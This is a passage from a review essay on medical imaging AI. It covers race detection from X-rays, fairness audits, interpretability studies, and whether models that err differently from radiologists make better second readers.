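Information about race was also present at every scale. When the team removed everything except fine detail, the networks still identified race well in images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. When the team removed the fine detail instead, the networks did well until the pictures were badly degraded. Forcing a model to rely on shape would therefore not stop it from detecting race, because coarse structure also carries the information.

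Researchers still disagree about where the information about race comes from. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between two sets of medical images in words, attributes race prediction largely to circumstances such as how hospitals take the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work that found that technical settings, including the direction of the view, contribute a lot. Gichoya's team had found that race remained predictable from images taken at a single hospital with a single machine. This counts against some of these explanations but not all, because staff can position patients differently or choose different settings on the same machine.

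Networks may also predict race indirectly from other kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks identified age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, worked poorly at other institutions and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that race was easy to predict from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but that the predictions relied mostly on fat and image artefacts outside it.

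### Why a real pattern can be the wrong evidence

A model trained to detect disease has no instruction to use race. It may do so anyway if race helps to predict the labels. Suppose hospital records show pneumonia in 10% of the patients in group A and 5% of those in group B, and a certain shadow is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the shadow = odds before × 6.

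For a patient in group A, the probability of pneumonia rises from 10% to 40%. For a patient in group B with an identical shadow, it rises from 5% to 24%. If doctors act on any probability above 30%, they treat the first patient and send the second home.

If the recorded rates are correct and stay that way, this model predicts better on average than one that ignores the group. But group B's recorded rate may be low because doctors missed half of its cases. The true rate would then be 10% in both groups, and the model would have learned to repeat the doctors' mistake. A test against the same records would count these misses as correct answers.

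The rates can also change from one hospital to the next. A pattern may identify race equally well in Boston and California but still be unreliable evidence of pneumonia, because the relation between race and pneumonia differs between the two places. If the doctor already considers the patient's background and doesn't know that the model's prediction also relies on it, the doctor will count the same information twice.

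A model's use of a personal trait is sometimes justified. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, point out that sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so it would be undesirable to stop a model from using it at all. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that relation can vary with place and time. They leave it to the people who deploy the model to decide whether to use race as a proxy. If those people want to use poverty as evidence, they can record it directly instead of having a network infer it from a trace of race in an X-ray.

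### What later studies found about diagnosis

Gichoya and colleagues state that their experiments did not establish new disparities in diagnosis, but they connected their result to earlier evidence, including the 2021 paper *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Underdiagnosis means declaring a sick patient healthy, and the chest X-ray models in that study did this more often to Black and female patients than to White and male ones. Together, the two findings suggest but do not prove that those models were using race.

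In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues looked for ways to tell whether a model uses information about characteristics such as race or merely contains it. One method was to resample the test patients so that differences between the groups in age or disease could not account for differences in error. Sutariya and Petersen report that the racial disparities tended to disappear after such corrections. They add that the disease models contained about as much information on race as a network trained only on everyday photographs. Learning to diagnose had therefore added little information on race. This makes it less likely that the models relied heavily on race, though a model could still use information it had from the start.

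Yang's team found stronger signs that models use information about personal traits when they diagnose disease. The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the personal trait and the training method. Models whose representations contained more information about the trait usually had larger gaps in error between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models that predicted "No Finding", the label for a healthy-looking X-ray. These correlations don't prove that the models used the information, because some training choices might increase both the information and the gap.

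Training methods that discouraged models from using these traits closed many of the gaps with little loss of AUC, but they made the models' probabilities less reliable for some groups. An example shows why equal error rates can conflict with reliable probabilities. Suppose a model detects 80% of the sick patients in each of two groups and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. If 40% of the first group are sick, 84% of its flagged patients are sick. If 20% of the second group are sick, 67% of its flagged patients are sick. The error rates are equal, but a flag is stronger evidence of disease in the first group than in the second.

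Equal treatment at one hospital also did not guarantee it elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and trait, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair on other collections. In another test, a model trained in California wrongly classified men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The models that contained the least information about personal traits tended to stay fairest at new sites.

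More recently, Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove information about race by cropping each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs before training a disease model. On images from an outside hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the model's representations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUC hardly changed (0.742 before, 0.738 after). Average differences in diagnosis between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on those images, but rose very slightly on images from the original hospital. These race scores are far below Gichoya's because Gichoya's networks were trained to identify race, while Sutariya and Petersen measured how well race could be predicted from a network trained to detect disease.

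Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed from the representations the information that a simple weighted sum could use to reveal sex, race or age. This reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between age groups. The result is better evidence than a correlation that the model used the information, because the team changed the information and the errors changed with it. But the improvement they report is for age, so it does not settle the question about race.

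The problem persists in large models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a leading chest X-ray model with radiologists on five datasets from several countries. The model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients in particular. The model also contained far more information about race than the radiologists could read from the images.

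The studies agree that a network can detect a patient's race from X-rays and that many diagnostic models make different errors for different groups. How much of this difference comes from the ability to detect race is uncertain and probably varies between models. A hospital that finds such differences has to address them whatever their cause.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for letting a model use a feature that people ignore. There must be a way to check the label without relying on human sight. The feature must keep working at new sites and with new equipment. People should be able to work with the machine without having to point at the feature. Someone must be able to audit the feature's effects, and the feature must not stand in for a protected trait, such as race, that should not affect the decision.

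| Feature and purpose | Independent check | Works at new sites | No need to point at it | Can be audited | Not a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop texture, to map fields | Yes, sowing records | Test each region and season | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine pigment, to detect melanoma | Yes, biopsy | Uncertain | Mostly | Only with skin-colour data | Uncertain |
| Retinal patterns, to predict heart attacks | Yes, later medical records | Age and sex do; the rest needs more tests | Yes | Yes | Partly age and sex |
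| Sheen on a weld, to find leaks | Yes, gas test | Until lamps or metal change | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Yes |
| Pixel traces, to detect generated images | Yes, pictures of known origin | Often not | Not in a public dispute | Partly | Usually |
| Signs of race, to diagnose disease | Often only doctors' reports | Identifies race, but not reliably disease | Yes | Only where hospitals record race | No |

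The independent check comes first because without it we can't tell whether the machine or people are right when they disagree. The gas test can settle a disagreement about a weld, but a chest X-ray dataset labelled from radiologists' reports can't show that a model detects more than radiologists do.

A test at one new site is only a minimum, because some shortcuts, such as the patients' positioning in the COVID-19 images, carry over from one collection to another. A useful test therefore changes the likely causes of a false pattern, such as the camera, the operator and the lighting, one at a time. For crops, it should also include another season, since a model could learn how plants looked in one dry summer.

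Under the condition about pointing, household robots can't rely on hidden textures to identify mugs, nor can cars rely on them to identify stop signs, because people have to refer to those objects and correct mistakes about them. A machine that sorts welds before anyone looks at them can use hidden textures. Most medical uses fall between these cases. A doctor can act on a warning about a particular lesion without seeing the pattern behind it, as long as the model marks the lesion and a biopsy can follow. A newspaper that accuses someone of publishing a fake has to give reasons that readers can examine, so it is better to use an invisible trace as a reason to investigate than as grounds for the accusation.

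An audit can work without a full explanation of the feature. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method that checks whether the gap in errors between groups grows and shrinks with how much information the model contains about a trait. This requires a record of the trait, and Gichoya's team recommend that medical datasets include self-reported race where possible. Common skin-image datasets contain no separate measurement of skin colour, so researchers often estimate it from the pixels. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) found that lighting can badly distort some of these estimates.

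A hospital has to test a model's privacy separately from its fairness. Askari and Golnari also tested whether an outsider could tell which patients' X-rays a model had been trained on. Two classifiers built on the same image model were almost equally good at diagnosis, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.766, but the AUC for identifying training patients was 0.694 for the simpler classifier and 0.907 for the other. Removing information about sex, race and age did not make these patients harder to identify.

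Applying the condition about protected traits takes some judgement. Age and sex are protected in many settings, yet doctors openly use both to estimate the risk of a heart attack. A retinal model that infers them is less objectionable than an X-ray model that infers race, but it still should not do so covertly. The clinic can enter age and sex as separate inputs so that a doctor can see their effect, and then test how much the photograph improves the estimate.

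A feature can meet some of these conditions and still be unsafe to rely on, as a lung model from August 2026 shows. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a network that uses chest X-rays to estimate how much of a full breath a patient can blow out in the first second. A low share is a sign of obstructed airways. A breathing test measures this share directly, so the label doesn't depend on what radiologists see. The evidence comes from one North American group of patients, and the researchers call it exploratory.

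Their audit by group found that the model's detection rate for obstruction was 32 percentage points lower in Asian patients than in White patients, and 46 points lower in patients aged 18 to 44 than in those aged 65 to 74. Obstruction was also less common among the Asian and younger patients in the data. The model may have learned to predict it less often in these groups, as in the example of the two patients with the same shadow, although the audit alone can't establish that.

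A clinic could lower the model's threshold for those groups, but it would then be openly using race to correct for a pattern that may itself depend on race. It would be safer to give the breathing test to everyone with symptoms, whatever the model predicts, and use the X-rays only to find others who should take it.

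## Do people work better with a model that sees as they do?

A model that sees X-rays more as a radiologist does might be easier for her to supervise but less useful to her as a second reader. If she supervises the model by checking its reports, she wants errors that she can foresee and explain, so that she knows which reports to check. If she reads every X-ray herself and uses the model as a second reader, she wants it to fail on different X-rays from the ones she gets wrong, because it can't help with a fracture that they both miss.

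*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict for AI tools in general. A human-like tool may be easier to predict, but a person and a tool with the same knowledge may do no better on a test together than either would alone.

### Can people tell what a model responds to?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how well people understood the features inside six vision transformers. CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are *foundation models*, general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The other two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained in the usual way, on labeled images.

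A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few patterns from a list of thousands. They treated each pattern as a feature and, for each of 559 photographs, picked the three that mattered most to the model's answer.

Participants saw nine photographs that activated a feature strongly, with maps of where it responded. In one task they clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected it to respond. If p is the share of pixels with a weaker response than the clicked one, and p₀ is the same share for a pixel with an average response, a click above the average scores

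0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

An average spot scores 0.5 and the strongest spot scores 1 for every feature and model. For example, if p₀ is 0.7, a click at p = 0.91 scores 0.85.

In the other task, people described the feature in words, and the team used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the pictures. CLIP was also one of the models being tested, but scoring with six other models gave similar results.

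The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-B had the highest click score, 0.86, while the foundation models of the same size scored between 0.71 and 0.80. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score. The table shows how the two measures correlated with other properties of the six models.

| Property of the model | Correlation with click scores | Correlation with fit of descriptions |
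|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy at labelling regions of a scene | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Relying on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Agreement on coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Features confined to small areas | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Only the results in the last two rows were statistically significant by the usual test. The team conclude that people understand a model better when it groups the world into the same broad categories as they do, and when each feature responds to a small area they can point to.

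Six models are very few for such conclusions. The team tested three measures of interpretability against nine properties, and one or two of those 27 tests would probably reach significance by chance. Six did, which is encouraging, but the three measures largely agree with one another, so the six results are not independent. The nonsignificant results are also weak evidence. A correlation of −0.77 is nearly as strong as one of 0.84, so the data can't rule out that more capable models are harder to understand. The team also warns that coarse agreement and small features may go together, which would make it hard to tell which one helps.

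The result for coarse similarity is also hard to reconcile with the AligNet experiments. In those experiments, before any alignment, a label-trained ViT-B agreed with people much less often than DINOv2 did on triplets of three different kinds of thing. The correlation of 0.84 between coarse agreement and click scores requires roughly the opposite order. The two teams may have used different versions of the models or calculated similarity differently, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the link between coarse agreement and interpretability is promising but unconfirmed.

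People may understand a feature and still not foresee the model's errors. For example, someone may know that a feature responds to wheels but not expect the model to label a wheelchair as a bicycle.

### Do human-like errors surprise people less?

According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a supervisor needs a rule for deciding, for each input, whether to trust the model. People seem to base their first rule on how they themselves would respond. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of the language model GPT-4o, and their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. If people likewise expect vision models to see as they do, they will foresee human-like errors without being trained to.

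People may also be slow to learn about other kinds of error. The participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

People can make some sense of strange errors, however. Zhou and Firestone (2018) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often pick out the label that a machine gave to an adversarial image. But the participants only had to choose between that label and alternatives, whereas a supervisor has to realise that an image will cause an error.

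Human-likeness also affects how people judge a model after it fails. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI designed to detect people near a train. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when a human would easily have seen the person.

Anthis's team tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use a tool. They showed 577 US adults an AI that drew diagrams from written instructions and failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new tasks, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid dropped from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were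 on easy tasks and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The errors on easy tasks were less human-like, but their pattern was about as simple to notice. Anthis and colleagues therefore suggest that people may care less about whether a tool resembles them than about whether they can learn where it fails. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it isn't like a person. However, the experiment measured bids for a diagram tool, not how well people predicted a vision model's errors.

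Understanding how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its outputs better, but they didn't notice its large mistakes more often. For one apartment, they made worse estimates than people who couldn't see the workings.

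The best evidence that a shared sense of similarity helps people comes from models that support their answers with earlier cases. If a model shows a doctor an earlier scan as a similar case, she learns little from it unless it also looks similar to her. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) trained models on both labels and human similarity judgements. The models remained accurate, chose examples that people found more similar, and helped people make better decisions. Shared similarity can therefore make a model's explanations more useful, but few studies have tested whether it makes errors easier to foresee.

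### When two readers miss the same thing

Suppose a person and a model each decide whether there is a fracture in the same X-rays, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If κ is their error consistency, the share on which both are wrong is

1% + 9% × κ.

| How the errors overlap | κ | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| On half of each one's errors | 0.44 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
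| Completely | 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Only a disagreement can alert anyone to a mistake, because when both readers agree on an X-ray, they have no reason to look again. In the last row, the person and the model agree on every X-ray, but one answer in ten is wrong.

A more human-like model is a worse check on people's work if it makes more of the same errors they do. Wolff's team found that blurring CLIP's input images raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. For two X-ray readers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the same rise would increase the share of X-rays that both misread from 3.5% to 4.3%.

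When the person and the model disagree, the hospital knows that one of them is wrong but not which one. If it settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the final answers would be wrong 10% of the time in all three rows. If it settled 70% of them correctly, the error rate would be 6.4% with independent errors and 8% with half the errors overlapping. Independent errors therefore improve the final answers only if the hospital settles disagreements better than chance.

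### How much a different kind of reader adds

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this opportunity for images. They distorted 1,200 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories with four levels of noise, making 4,800 pictures. The 145 participants made nearly 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five CNNs, including AlexNet and VGG-19, classified the same pictures.

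A statistical program then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. In its underlying theory, the accuracy of a mixed pair increases with

r = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρd_H d_M)/(1 − ρ²)],

where d_H and d_M measure how clearly the person's and the machine's evidence separates the right label from the wrong ones. The correlation ρ measures how far their confidence in each label goes up and down together. (It is calculated differently from κ, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.)

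The team estimated ρ at about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. Suppose a person has a d of 1. Adding an equally good person gives the pair an r of 1.08, while adding an equally good network gives 1.20. A network with a d of only 0.8 still gives 1.09, slightly more than the second person. If the network's d is 0.5, the pair has an r of only 1.01, so a second person would be the better choice.

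The experiment supported this. A person paired with a network of similar accuracy often beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks, a harder test than beating one person or one network. Pairing a person with AlexNet sometimes failed because AlexNet was too inaccurate. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, also found that a simple combination of human and AI answers beat people, AI and pairs of AIs, even where the AI was more accurate than people overall.

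Much of the gain came from using information about which answer was more likely to be right. At the highest noise level, combining the labels alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the program also used the person's and the model's confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be as independent as possible of the judgement of the person receiving it. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human vision.

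The networks in that experiment are old, and some newer models make more human-like errors. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors on distorted images still overlap more with other people's than with almost any model's. Outside vision, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5% and a language model 65.3%. Someone who picked the correct answer whenever either the group or the model gave it would have scored over 78%.

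### Why real pairs fall short

When people have to combine an AI's answers with their own, the pair often does worse than the better of the two would alone. The largest summary is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports most of its findings as differences in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The pair did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the pair 69% and people alone 55%.

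*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested a model that checks X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. The model alone detected 81.7% of cases. Three radiologists detected 49.7% without the model and 47.6% with it. With the model, they correctly cleared 93% of unaffected children, up from 77.1%, compared with 81.7% for the model alone. Radiologists using the model were therefore better than the model alone at clearing unaffected children but much worse at detecting cases. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three radiologists, one of whom accounted for most of the improvement.

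A larger experiment suggests why doctors gain so little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists a model's estimated probabilities of disease on chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the data as assessments of 324 X-rays by 227 radiologists. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the model's estimate too little weight and ignored how far it depended on evidence they had already seen.

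If a person and a model rely on the same evidence, treating their judgments as independent counts that evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 80%. If the model bases its answer on the same shadow and also gives 80%, she has learned nothing new. If she treats its answer as a separate opinion, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or about 94%.

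*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the model than without it, but one who double-counts shared evidence can. In that case, a more capable model can even make the pair less accurate. The risk should be greater when the model relies on the same features as the radiologist, because more of their evidence overlaps.

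People can also adopt a model's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared pairs of faces. On two comparisons that the algorithm got wrong, those who trusted it averaged 1.55 correct answers when they didn't see its answers and 1.06 when they did.

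Working with a model may change the errors people make alone. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had received advice from a biased AI still made its errors after the advice stopped, and made more of them than people who had never received it. A hospital that starts with two independent readers might gradually lose that independence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists for five years as they used a model to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with the model dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, which could mean that they had learned from the model or had stopped questioning it.

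Other medical results are more favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a randomised trial of breast screening that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. AI also reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that AI usually helps readers find more fractures. These are gains over people working without AI, so they don't show that people with AI would beat the model alone.

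### A model that agrees when people are sure

People may ignore a model's good advice because it contradicts them on other images. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) formalize this in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* They assume that a person keeps her own answer when she is confident, and that when she is unsure she follows the model with probability 1 − D, where D is how often the model contradicts her on the images she is confident about.

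Suppose that on images where she is unsure, she is right half the time and the model is right 80% of the time. If D is 0.1, she follows the model nine times in ten and scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%. If D is 0.4, she follows it six times in ten and scores 68%. She follows it less often even when it is right to contradict her.

Amin and colleagues tested several training methods on photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The team used data from a pilot study to simulate people who were 65.1% accurate without help.

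| Model | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree where people are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, using the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

A model trained only for agreement made the simulated people less accurate than they were without help. They did best with a combination of a model trained for agreement and one trained to fill people's gaps, but the two models were 7.5 points more accurate without the person. The result also depends on the assumption about trust. Anthis's experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because errors on easy tasks put people off only slightly, if at all.

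### Shared concepts, separate errors

A system might avoid the conflict by sharing people's concepts but making mistakes on different images. People already do this: two radiologists mean the same thing by "fracture" and still miss different ones. In the model-vs-human experiments, people all knew what a cat and a chair were, yet their average error consistency was only 0.43.

Still, Steyvers found that two people's judgements were more alike than those of a person and a network. Two people share concepts and also have similar eyes and brains, and his data cannot show how much each contributes to the similarity.

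Wolff's experiment suggests that the image itself affects which errors a model makes. Blurring changed which pictures CLIP got wrong, although its weights, and so whatever concepts it had learned, stayed the same. A designer could try the reverse and give a model sharper pictures than people see, or a different sensor, so that it made errors on different pictures than people do but still used familiar categories.

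In AligNet, training on human similarity judgements made models uncertain about more of the triplets that people found hard. If the same happened with X-rays, the model would become less helpful on the ones where a radiologist most needs a second opinion. But those triplets tested judgements of similarity, and the model's errors in naming objects might not change in the same way.

The interpretability results are more hopeful because they linked understanding to coarse similarity rather than fine similarity. A model could therefore sort images into categories that a radiologist recognises, while detecting faint changes at the edge of a bone that she would overlook. If its result differed from hers, she could look at that edge again. If a model relied on a pattern in the retina that no doctor can see, its errors might be even more independent of a doctor's, but the doctor would need another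 test to decide which result was right, because looking again would not help.

Researchers could test this directly by training a copy of one model on coarse human judgements and giving radiologists either the original or the copy. If the copy's errors were easier to predict but still occurred on different X-rays from the radiologists' errors, the same model could both work under a radiologist's supervision and act as a second reader. If the copy erred on more of the same X-rays as the radiologists, the hospital would have to choose between those two uses.
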